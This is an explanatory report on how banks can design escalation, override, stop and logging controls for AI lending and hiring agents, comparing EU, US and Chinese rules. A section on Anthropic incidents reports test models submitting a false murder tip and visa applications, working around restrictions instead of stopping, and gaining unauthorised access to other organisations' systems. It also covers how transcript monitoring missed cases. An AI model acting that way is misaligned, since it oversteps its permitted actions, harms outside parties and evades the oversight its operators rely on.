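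An action can fall within an agent's written limits without being "intended". Suppose a client authorises an agent to trade and asks it to keep her portfolio cautious. The agent sells a volatile fund, which leaves her with a large tax bill. The sale was within the agent's actual authority, but she probably did not intend it. A firm could reduce this risk by requiring the agent to ask before any sale with a taxable gain above a set amount.

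FINRA's report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing Rule 3110 binds brokerage firms whatever technology they use. It requires each firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's rules. A firm that lets an agent trade without adequate supervision can therefore violate the rule.

### What California counts as human involvement

The California privacy agency's binding rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on such decisions. The duties apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.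 Without such a person, a business must generally notify people beforehand, let them opt out (with some exceptions), and explain on request how it used the technology.

Lending and hiring both count as significant decisions, but the rules will probably affect the bank's recruitment agent more than its loan agent. California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, which includes most of the data a bank collects to decide a consumer loan but not ordinary job applications. A recruiter in Los Angeles who confirms the agent's rejections without opening the applications would not meet the definition, even if the bank's policy describes her as the decision-maker.

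### The dispute over firmer rules

Federal supervisors defend flexible guidance by arguing that agents are changing too quickly for detailed rules. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly. An agency can revise a guide for examiners much faster than a regulation, because changing a regulation normally requires public consultation. However, banks cannot be sure in advance that their controls are sufficient, and a later version of the guidance may raise doubts about an agent already in use.

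Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* suggests that, because banks may be unable to test every scenario before deployment, supervisors could give more weight to continuous monitoring, ongoing audit and circuit breakers, which stop a system when something goes wrong.

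A circuit breaker set at $5,000 an hour would have stopped the faulty refund program after 125 refunds instead of 50,000. It would be much less effective against an agent that refuses slightly too many applicants from one ethnic group, because no single hour would look unusual. A bank has to look for that kind of error by comparing outcomes over months, and preferably also by testing the agent before it handles any borrower's application.

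Banks want more clarity, and in March 2026 two of their trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, urged the federal standards institute NIST to develop voluntary, technology-neutral guidance on deploying agents (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, 2026). The Treasury had already issued an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial services in February, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*, 2026).

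More guidance of this kind would give banks a common vocabulary and examples, but it would not protect them from an examiner who disagreed. To protect them, a regulator would have to commit to accepting certain controls as sufficient, which comes close to the detailed rules that supervisors want to avoid. Banks can ask for such a commitment when they respond to the agencies' planned request for information on banks' use of AI, which may inform future supervisory expectations, according to Orrick (2026).

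Some commentators want banks to stop waiting for new guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name an individual, rather than a committee or department, who is accountable for each agent in its critical processes. A bank can answer that without new guidance, and an examiner would probably learn more from the answer than from a long policy document.

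According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, state attorneys general called on Congress in September to be stricter about AI, whereas federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. The attorneys general made this request before the OCC framework appeared.

In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports. She warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

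Under the OCC's revised procedures of August 2026, when examiners issue a formal notice telling a bank to fix a problem, their findings must reflect financial risk and rest on objective facts and sound reasoning, according to Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus*. The OCC keeps its underlying enforcement powers. These conditions should protect a bank from formal criticism over a missing record for its meeting-room assistant. They could also make it harder for examiners to act on an agent that moves money and has no stop button but has not yet caused a loss. Warren's objection is strongest in such cases, because an agent can go from no losses to very large ones overnight.

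The supervisors' argument about speed is persuasive against rules that name particular technologies or prescribe technical tests, but weaker against a short rule based on the OCC's own criteria, which do not depend on the technology. For example, a rule could require banks to be able to stop any system that can move money without prior approval. That rule would cover both the ten-line refund program and the newest agent, and would be unlikely to need revision when the next model comes out.

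## Deciding when a person steps in, and making the override work

A bank can build a reliable stop button into its loan agent and still lose money if nobody learns in time that they should press it. The control program can hold an action before it happens and escalate the case to an employee, or an employee who notices a bad decision can override it afterwards. The bank has to choose which of these to rely on for each kind of action, and then employ enough people to do the work.

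### What sends a case to a person

An escalation trigger is a condition that makes the control program hold an action and pass the case to a person. The usual triggers are a large amount, an irreversible action, an effect on a third party, low confidence in the result, and a departure from the agent's authorised purpose. The table shows one possible set for the loan agent.

| Trigger | Possible rule | Who receives the case | Time limit | What the agent does meanwhile |
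|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | A refund above $40 | Complaints clerk | One working day | Adds no further late fees |
| Irreversibility | Paying out a loan to an account the borrower added this week | Payments officer | One hour | Keeps the money in the bank |
| Third party | A change that raises what a guarantor may owe | Loan officer | Two working days | Leaves both people's terms as they are |
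| Low confidence | Two readings of the same payslip that differ by more than 5% | Loan officer | One working day | Collects other documents but does not assess the loan |
| Departure from purpose | A request for a tool or type of loan outside the written purpose | Manager responsible for the agent | One hour | Stops work on the case |

Amounts are the easiest trigger for human review to program, and confidence is the hardest. A language model can misread a payslip and still rate its answer as certain, so the bank should not rely on that rating. It is safer to have the program read the payslip twice, or with two different models, and escalate to a person when the results disagree. This misses errors that both readings share. For example, if the payslip prints a yearly bonus in the monthly pay column, both readings may give the same wrong income.

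Third parties need their own trigger for human review because they are not in the conversation. A borrower who asks for a longer loan can agree to the extra interest for herself, but her brother, who guaranteed the loan, has not agreed to the change.

### Who decides, and what happens while they do

The person who receives a case must be able to settle it. A complaints clerk who may refund only $100 can do nothing with a $400 dispute except pass it on, and the borrower waits twice. The bank can avoid this by routing cases according to what the decision requires instead of who happens to be free. (The EU's rules on an overseer's competence and authority point the same way.)

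The time limit for a person to respond should depend on when the harm would occur. Suppose a borrower asks on a Friday to postpone Monday's payment by 20 days, but the agent may grant only 14. If a loan officer first sees the request on Tuesday, the loan system will already have charged a late fee. Doing nothing until a person answers would hurt the borrower in this case, even though it sounds cautious. The agent should suspend the late fee over the weekend, since the bank can easily restore it, and tell her when to expect a decision.

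The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If silence counted as approval, actions could go ahead without review whenever staff were busy. An unanswered case should go to a more senior person, while the agent keeps to whichever option is easiest to undo. The hold should cover the whole case, not just one tool request, because the model may otherwise try to reach the same result with another tool.

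### When an override comes too late

An override after the event works only if a person can notice the error, decide what to do and do it before the action becomes final. A loan officer may have weeks to correct a wrong repayment date. But if the agent pays $8,000 to a fraudster who empties the account within ten minutes, the officer can reverse the decision in the bank's records but cannot get the money back. Nor can the officer undo the disclosure if the agent emails a borrower's payslips to a stranger.

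For such actions, a right to override is useless unless someone can use it beforehand. The bank can require approval, or it can keep the action reversible for longer, for example by holding payments to new accounts for an hour or keeping deleted files for thirty days. A delay helps only if someone reviews the action before the delay ends. If staff check the list of held payments every two hours, a one-hour hold makes borrowers wait and can still expire before anyone sees the payment.

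As a rough rule, approval is worth requiring when a review costs less than the average loss it prevents. That average is the chance that the action is wrong, times the chance that a reviewer catches the error, times the loss that catching it prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a review costs $3 and reviewers catch 70% of errors. If 2% of $40 refunds are wrong, reviewing a refund saves an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × $40, or 56 cents, so a bank should let refunds through without review. If 0.5% of $8,000 payouts are wrong and the money is unrecoverable, reviewing a payout saves an average of 0.005 × 0.7 × $8,000, or $28, so the bank should require approval.

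A bank making this calculation will tend to count only its own losses. If it wrongly refuses a loan, it loses one customer's interest, but the borrower may lose a car or a flat. The law also requires a person's involvement in some decisions whatever the result of the calculation, for example through the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions.

### What each government asks for

The Chinese opinions treat intervention mainly as a technology to develop. In the translation by Geopolitechs, point 2 calls for security tools that improve the ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. Point 10 adds regular risk identification and early warning, and calls for stronger joint review by people and machines, with the ability to intercept and block. Its stated aim is to prevent systemic security risks, which are a different kind of problem from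 one borrower being wrongly refused a loan. Neither point specifies what should trigger a review, who should receive the case or how quickly they must answer. A user who has the final say under point 6 therefore has no set procedure for exercising it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is much more specific about what an overseer must be able to do. Under paragraph 4(d), as published by the European Commission, the overseer can decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a loan officer could take an unusual application away from the agent, ignore its proposed refusal, replace the refusal with an approval, or withdraw a refusal already sent. The bank needs a working control for each of these actions, because a screen with only "confirm" and "return to agent" would not let the officer approve the loan.

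Paragraph 4(e) requires a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Switching off the model may not be enough for an agent. Suppose an agent is replacing a borrower's old loan with a cheaper one, and has paid off the first but not yet set up repayments on the second. If an employee cuts it off then, the borrower has no repayment schedule for the new loan, and the first missed instalment may count against her. A safer stop would complete or undo the current case, accept no new ones, cancel any payments the agent has scheduled and pass the open cases to staff. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, regards overriding and interrupting as the two powers that determine the level of human oversight.

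Article 14 does not require the system to escalate anything by itself. An agent could comply with paragraph 4 by waiting for a person to notice a problem, if this was proportionate to the risk. It would rarely be proportionate for a high-risk agent that acts thousands of times a day, but the provider has to reach that conclusion without a rule on what should trigger escalation.

The OCC framework comes closest to describing an escalation process, but the process is optional for banks. According to Morrison Foerster, the level of human involvement, whether in the loop or on the loop, may depend on a use's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume. Volume matters because an approval step that works for 50 payouts a day may fail at 5,000. The performance monitoring component suggests adjusting thresholds and escalation to the use, and watching for rare events that could cause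 serious harm as well as for average performance, since an agent that is right 99.9% of the time can still make its mistakes on the largest payments.

For more consequential or autonomous uses, the resilience component suggests that a bank document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the agent, keep the business running, recover, escalate and compensate those affected. Testing matters most because many organisations have never tried their stop procedure, and the first trial often shows that it depends on a password held by one employee, who may be away. But the OCC sets no deadline and does not name who should receive a case, so an examiner can only compare the bank's actions with its plan.

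### Suspending the agent and reporting incidents

Under Article 26 of the AI Act, if a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

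Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last category matters most for lending. If the agent has been refusing applicants because of their ethnic origin, the bank has a serious incident even if every system worked. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report an incident to the authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties take effect for the loan agent in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

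Financial firms in the EU already report major technology incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). In the United States, a 2022 rule requires banks to tell their federal supervisor about computer-security incidents that materially disrupt their business. China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover incidents such as leaks of more than a million people's data and direct losses above 5 million yuan.

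| Rule | What sets it off | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, including a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually within 15 days |
| EU DORA | A major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware |
| US bank rule | A security incident that materially disrupts the bank | 36 hours after the bank determines that one has occurred |
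| Chinese incident measures | A cybersecurity incident above set thresholds | 4 hours, or 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure |

The faster deadlines apply to failures of systems and data. An agent that runs without technical faults but wrongly refuses a thousand borrowers would probably not trigger the American rule or the Chinese measures, because it causes no disruption or data leak. Only the AI Act covers wrong decisions themselves, and only if they breach rights or cause serious harm. A bank that wants to learn about ordinary bad decisions has to set its own threshold for reporting them.

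The White House has also started to demand reports from AI companies. Its task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that notifying and correcting incidents was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of the task force's leaders will build a system for AI labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The statement addresses "SI companies", so it probably does not reach a bank that only uses an agent, but the bank's supplier may have to report an incident that happened on the bank's systems.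 The contract between the bank and the supplier should specify who notifies whom.

### A false tip that went unnoticed

The statement followed incidents at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips on unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the form, indicating it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).

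Nobody intervened because nobody knew about the incidents. Anthropic discovered them in late September, about ten weeks after the tip, and told the police on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The tip did no harm because of a filter on the receiving side, which Anthropic did not control.

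A test model had also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, so here too the recipient stopped the action. Anthropic reported the May application over four months after the model submitted it.

Anthropic had the technical means to override its model, and could have stopped the run or withdrawn the false tip the same afternoon. But a person had to notice the problem first, and a form sent to a real website looks much like thousands of harmless ones in a log. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic describes the impact of the cases it has identified as minimal. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which prevents more false tips without relying on someone to notice them.

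The incidents also suggest putting escalation triggers in the control program rather than relying on instructions to the model. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reports that in one case the model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. An instruction such as "ask before you submit" works only if the model follows it. If the control program blocks the submission until a person approves it, the bank does not have to rely on the model to stop, but it must also block other ways of reaching the same result.

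The volume of records also makes problems hard to notice. After four more serious incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, or records of its models' work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. People would have needed about 767,000 hours to do this at five minutes each. The search found nothing else as severe. An earlier, narrower search, also by an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts containing one of the four incidents, and the company found them only while preparing files for an outside evaluator. Automated review can cover far more transcripts than people could, but it still misses incidents that fall outside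 what someone has thought to search.

### How many reviewers the bank needs

Escalation moves work from the agent to people. In an example with invented figures, the loan agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the triggers escalate 4% of them, and a reviewer needs five minutes per case. The 400 escalated cases take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to review each day. An employee who spends six hours and forty minutes a day reviewing can handle 80 cases, so the bank needs five reviewers.

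Five reviewers is a minimum that assumes nobody is ill and cases arrive evenly. If half of the day's cases come in between nine and noon, five reviewers can finish 180 of those 200, and the other 20 wait. The delay matters little for a fee dispute but may break the one-hour limit on a payout. Six or seven reviewers would be more realistic, plus someone for evenings if the agent runs through the night.

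Suppose a manager lowers the thresholds after a bad week, and the triggers now escalate 20% of actions. Reviewers face 2,000 cases a day, or 167 hours of work, which requires 25 people. If the bank still has five, either the backlog grows by 1,600 cases a day or the reviewers spend one minute on each case instead of five. Most will shorten their reviews, because managers can see a backlog but can't see that a review was careless.

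Extra escalations can therefore reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose the original 400 cases contain 20 errors, and reviewers with five minutes per case find 70% of them, or 14. If the bank makes its rule five times stricter, the escalated cases include ten more errors, but reviewers with one minute per case find only 40% of the 30, or 12.

By the same calculation, if the bank suspended the agent and had to do all 10,000 actions by hand at five minutes each, it would need 125 people the next morning. Managers who know this may hesitate to press the stop button even when they should. The decision is easier if they can stop only part of the agent's work, for example by blocking payouts and refusals while letting it keep answering questions.

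### How often reviewers catch an error

Researchers have studied automation bias since long before language models. In an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computerised aid and some without. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to alert them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. The participants were not pilots, but the result has held up reasonably well in other settings.

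Experienced people are less likely to follow an AI system's wrong suggestions, but they still often do. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced were right in 80% and 20% of cases, respectively.

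Studies from 2025 found similar effects with newer systems. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small, but it suggests that a training course may not solve the problem.

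A 2025 hiring experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues is closer to the bank's recruitment agent. They had 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the system strongly favoured one group, they followed it in up to 90% of cases. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake. Professional recruiters might resist the system more, or less if they have 200 applications to check in a morning.

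The effort an override requires can also affect whether people use it. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check an AI system's suggestions. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many approval screens also make it harder to disagree than to agree. For example, a loan officer can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write three paragraphs to overturn it. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the incentive to agree.

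Good agents also make the reviewer's job harder because their mistakes are rare, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for weapons and tools in simulated baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who has approved 300 correct proposals in a row is in much the same position as the people who rarely saw a target.

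Monitoring without approvals can also fail. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, nominally a human on the loop, watched a video on a phone. IT Revolution notes that the software had detected the pedestrian but repeatedly misclassified her, and that it carried on instead of alerting the driver.

A bank can measure how often its own reviewers catch errors by running the "forced error" tests that AESIA recommends. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 80%. The bank should mix the planted errors with many correct proposals, because reviewers who expect an error in every batch will look harder than usual.

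### The case for fewer approvals

Some commentators conclude that people should mostly stop approving individual decisions. SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) calls it a "comforting fiction" that people can supervise AI one decision at a time, because AI systems now make millions of decisions a second in areas such as fraud detection and trading. This argument is plainly right for those areas, but it is less convincing for a loan agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, where five people can review the 400 that matter most.

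The better argument for fewer approvals is that reviewers who see only doubtful cases find errors more often, and so have a reason to keep paying attention. Users of coding agents seem to make a similar change on their own, from approving every action to stepping in when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's February 2026 data on its agent Claude Code, newcomers let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. However, these figures come from ordinary use, not an experiment, and they don't show how many errors either group missed. A programmer can also usually undo a bad change to a file, whereas a borrower can't undo the loss of a flat.

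One objection to relying on triggers is that the bank writes them for the risks it has thought of, and the worst errors may be ones it hasn't. Anthropic, for example, seems not to have had a rule about murder tips. If a person had to approve every action, someone would at least see each unexpected one, even if that person was tired. The bank also saves money with each approval it drops, which may bias its risk analysis toward dropping more.

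People can also lose the skills they need to intervene when they rarely have to. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that human control over AI may be eroding the competence it depends on, and argues that rules should require people to show they can override the system, not just be present. A loan officer who hasn't assessed an application from scratch for two years may not be able to tell when the agent has wrongly refused one. Asking her to approve fewer decisions would make this worse, but so would having her confirm hundreds without thinking. Her judgement would probably benefit more from deciding a few applications each week before she sees the agent's answer.

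The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning recommends limiting what a system may do alone and requiring approval for consequential actions, because an agent can take hundreds of actions in one task. Nobody can review every one, but reviewing none may be negligent in some contexts.

The evidence favours this position, but fewer approvals are safer only if the bank also checks the actions that no longer need approval. In the invented example, 9,600 actions a day go through without review. If 0.5% of them are wrong, there are 48 errors a day, more than twice as many as among all the escalated actions. A reviewer who checks 50 of these unreviewed actions at random each day will find about one error every four days. Over a few months, these checks will show which kinds of action go wrong, so the bank can adjust its triggers, though the checks themselves will directly protect few borrowers.

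Random checks don't help with irreversible actions, because they find the error after the money has gone. The bank should therefore deal with these actions first, either requiring approval for all of them or reducing the agent's authority until its reviewers can handle the number. If the reviewers then have too little time for refunds, the bank can let the agent make those on its own.

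## Recording authorisations, escalations and overrides

An inspector reviewing an agent's actions months later must rely on what the bank recorded at the time to judge whether the agent stayed within its authority. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but none of its record-keeping rules expressly requires a bank to record why a person overrode an agent. China's Implementation Opinions call for traceable behaviour but mostly ask for research into it. In April 2026, US bank supervisors withdrew their advice on analysing overrides.

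### What an inspector must be able to reconstruct

Suppose a borrower applies for a $6,000 loan and sends payslips from two employers. The loan agent counts the income from only one and proposes a refusal. The control program holds the refusal, and a loan officer approves the loan instead. An inspector who later examines the case needs to know who authorised the agent to assess such loans, on what conditions, and what the agent did. She also needs to know whether the case went to a person, what that person decided, and why.

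The control program can record much of this automatically, because every tool request passes through it. But a manager usually grants the authorisation weeks earlier in a separate document, and nobody knows the loan officer's reason until she writes it down. A bank can therefore have thousands of log entries about what its agent did but be unable to show that the agent was allowed to do it.

The control program should write the log, since a model that summarises its own work may leave out a failed attempt. The program should also log the checks that an action passed. If it records only the cases it escalated, an inspector can't find the ones it should have escalated but didn't.

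The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), since withdrawn, called for documentation that would let people unfamiliar with a model understand how it operates. A bank can test its decision records similarly by asking an employee from another department to explain a case using only its record. If the employee has to ask the loan officer for an explanation, the record is incomplete.

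### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help the provider and deployer identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act does not list the events that a credit or recruitment system must record.

It does set a minimum for logs of remote biometric identification, which must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the match. The football club in the earlier example would have to record which two people confirmed that a man at the gate was a banned fan, but not their reasons.

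The forum post *Article 14 at runtime* interprets Article 12 as calling for a log that reveals tampering and links each action to the agent's identity, the decision on that action and the evidence for the decision. This is a sensible design, but Article 12 does not mention tampering or require a record of every action. The post also reports that deployers are most uncertain about whether to log each action, each session or daily totals. Daily totals would be too little for the loan agent, because an inspector couldn't learn from "42 refusals reviewed" what happened to any one borrower.

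Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change that period. Banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation required by financial services law, so they may have to keep them longer.

The words "under their control" matter if a supplier runs the agent on its own servers. The supplier may then hold the full log while the bank has only the messages and results that reached its own systems. The bank should secure access to the log in the contract, before it has a dispute with a borrower or the supplier.

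The Act also requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before sale, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs. It describes the system rather than individual cases, so an inspector who arrives in the third year could learn from it how the approval screen was meant to work, but not who used the screen for a particular borrower.

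None of these provisions expressly requires a record of the reason for an override. One can reasonably read Article 12 as covering the fact that an override happened, since a deployer can hardly monitor an agent without knowing this. It is harder to read the article as covering the reason, because a system can't record a reason automatically unless someone has entered it.

Article 86 comes closer, entitling people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that harm them and of the decision's main elements. If an officer refuses a loan that the agent recommended, the bank will need her reason to answer the borrower. If she approves a loan against the agent's advice, the borrower has no cause to ask for an explanation, so the bank could leave her reason unrecorded. Yet in such cases she may have found a mistake that the agent is also making with other borrowers.

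### Traceability and agent identity in China

Point 7 of the Implementation Opinions calls for technologies that keep agents within the law, such as built-in rules. In the translation by Geopolitechs, it also proposes to "explore the use of blockchain and related technologies" to make agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in key uses. Exploring a technology is a task for researchers and standards bodies. Point 7 doesn't set a record format or retention period, or define the key uses, though the commentary predicts that companies in fields such as finance will need evidence of traceability before they can enter the market.

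The basic technique uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text and that changes if the text does. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry. If an employee later changes a refund in entry 1,000 from $400 to $40, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 1,001.

*Article 14 at runtime* recommends such logs because they reveal tampering without a trusted third party. If the bank holds the only copy, they don't reveal all tampering, because an employee with full access could change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint. The bank can prevent this by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor. With a blockchain, several organisations hold copies of the chain. That could be worthwhile when agents from different companies deal with one another and no company trusts another's log,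 but it seems excessive for one bank's loan agent. Neither technique checks whether an entry is correct, so if the agent misreads a payslip, the log will still contain the wrong income.

Work on identity has gone further than work on blockchain. Point 4 only proposes exploring platforms where developers could register agents and give them digital identities. However, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that China's market regulator released a national standard on connecting agents on 26 June 2026. Its seven parts cover topics from overall architecture to identity codes and tool use, and it aims to create a single identity management framework for all agents.

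Identity codes would help in the earlier case, where a marketing agent asked the loan agent which borrowers had received a pay rise. If both agents use the same account, an inspector can't tell from the log which one made the request. Separate codes would let her identify the agent, but not who authorised the request or which version of the model was running that day, so the bank has to record those itself.

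Cao does not say whether the standard is mandatory. Mandatory Chinese national standards have the prefix GB and recommended ones have GB/T, so the bank should check the prefix before telling its board that Chinese law requires identity codes.

Older Chinese laws require some records. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, but these cover the network's operation and security, not loan decisions. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company must assess the impact on people before it uses their data for automated decisions, and must keep the assessment and a record of the processing for at least three years. The assessment would cover the loan agent as a whole. The law is less clear on whether the record of processing must cover each decision, and it does not mention overrides.

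### What US supervisors dropped in 2026

The most specific official advice on overrides was in SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk issued by the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve. The agencies observed that users of almost any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output, and they treated each override as a sign that the model was not performing as intended or had limitations. Banks were to "evaluate the reasons for overrides and track and analyze override performance". A high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, often meant that the model needed revision.

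SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, does not contain the word "override". The text published by the Federal Reserve mentions only that documentation can support "the tracking of recommendations, responses, and exceptions". The agencies kept that general phrase almost unchanged from the 2011 guidance but dropped the specific advice on overrides.

An exception usually means a departure from the bank's own policy, such as using a model before anyone has validated it. A loan officer who overrides a score within her authority is following the policy, so a bank could track every exception and still not know how often its officers override the model. SR 26-2 mentions "overlays", but these are general adjustments to a model's output, such as adding two points to every estimate of default, not decisions about one borrower.

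The guidance's loss of force probably matters more than its new wording. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. SR 26-2 does not have that force and does not cover agents, so a bank that followed the 2011 advice for its loan agent today would do so by choice.

The OCC framework covers agents and includes "Documentation & Auditability" under assurance, the pillar concerned with evidence that a bank's controls continue to work effectively. If a bank requires an officer to review every refusal, the evidence is a dated record of each review, not the policy itself. Morrison Foerster adds that a bank's internal reports may include control exceptions, incidents and compensation paid to customers.

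An empty reason field alone is unlikely to bring a formal notice, because the narrower standards for supervisory criticism also steer examiners away from "process and documentation concerns", according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

Consumer credit law is stricter. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to keep certain records for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision. These are the application, the recorded information the lender used to evaluate it, the notice of the decision, and any written statement of reasons for refusing the loan. The agent's assessment probably counts as information used in the evaluation, even if the officer rejected it.

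### A record of one overridden refusal

The table shows how the bank might record the case of the borrower with two employers. "Optional" marks texts that a bank may follow but that do not bind it.

| Field | Sample entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Case and times | Application 20417; proposal at 10:02, decision at 10:31 | EU: Article 12 |
| Agent and model version | Loan agent, its identity code, model installed on 3 March | EU: Article 12, in part; China: June 2026 standard, for the code |
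| Authority in force | Permitted-use record, version 6: the agent proposes refusals and a loan officer decides | US: OCC framework (optional); China: point 6 (policy) |
| Who granted it | Head of consumer lending, 2 February | US: OCC framework (optional) |
| Borrower's permission | Consent at 09:40 to fetch payslips from both employers | EU: GDPR, if the bank relies on consent; China: point 6 (policy) |
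| Information used | Two payslips and a credit score | US: Regulation B; EU: Article 12, in part |
| Agent's proposal | Refuse, because a monthly income of $1,900 is too low | US: Regulation B; EU: Article 12 |
| Escalation | Rule: every refusal; sent to a loan officer at 10:02 | US: OCC framework (optional) |
| Reviewer | Name and role; may approve loans of up to $10,000 | Good practice; the EU requires names only for remote biometric identification |
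| Decision | Approve $6,000 | US: Regulation B; EU: Article 12, on a reasonable reading |
| Reason for the override | The agent left out the second employer; total income is $3,400 | Good practice; US guidance advised it until April 2026 |
| What the reviewer examined | Both payslips, for six minutes | Good practice |
| Follow-up | Error reported to the agent's owner; repayments to be checked after a year | Good practice; US guidance advised similar analysis until April 2026 |

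The officer has to type only the reason, which takes her perhaps twenty seconds. The bank's systems can fill in the other fields up to her decision. Without the reason, the agent's owner would know only that somebody disagreed, and wouldn't know to search for other borrowers who have two employers.

### How records fail

Many logs contain an agent's outputs but not the authorisation in force at the time. Suppose an inspector finds that a bank's agent issued a $60 refund in March, and the settings file shows a limit of $40. If the limit was $100 in March and a manager has since lowered it, the refund was proper, but the bank can't prove it without the old version of the file. The bank can avoid this problem by archiving each version and including the version number in every log record.

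The record of an override can also be split between two systems. If the agent records its proposal in one system and the officer approves the loan in another, nobody can see that the officer overrode the agent without matching the two records by hand. Shared case numbers are a simple remedy if the bank introduces them at the start. American Banker lists records management among the departments that must rethink their assumptions now that machines act without being asked.

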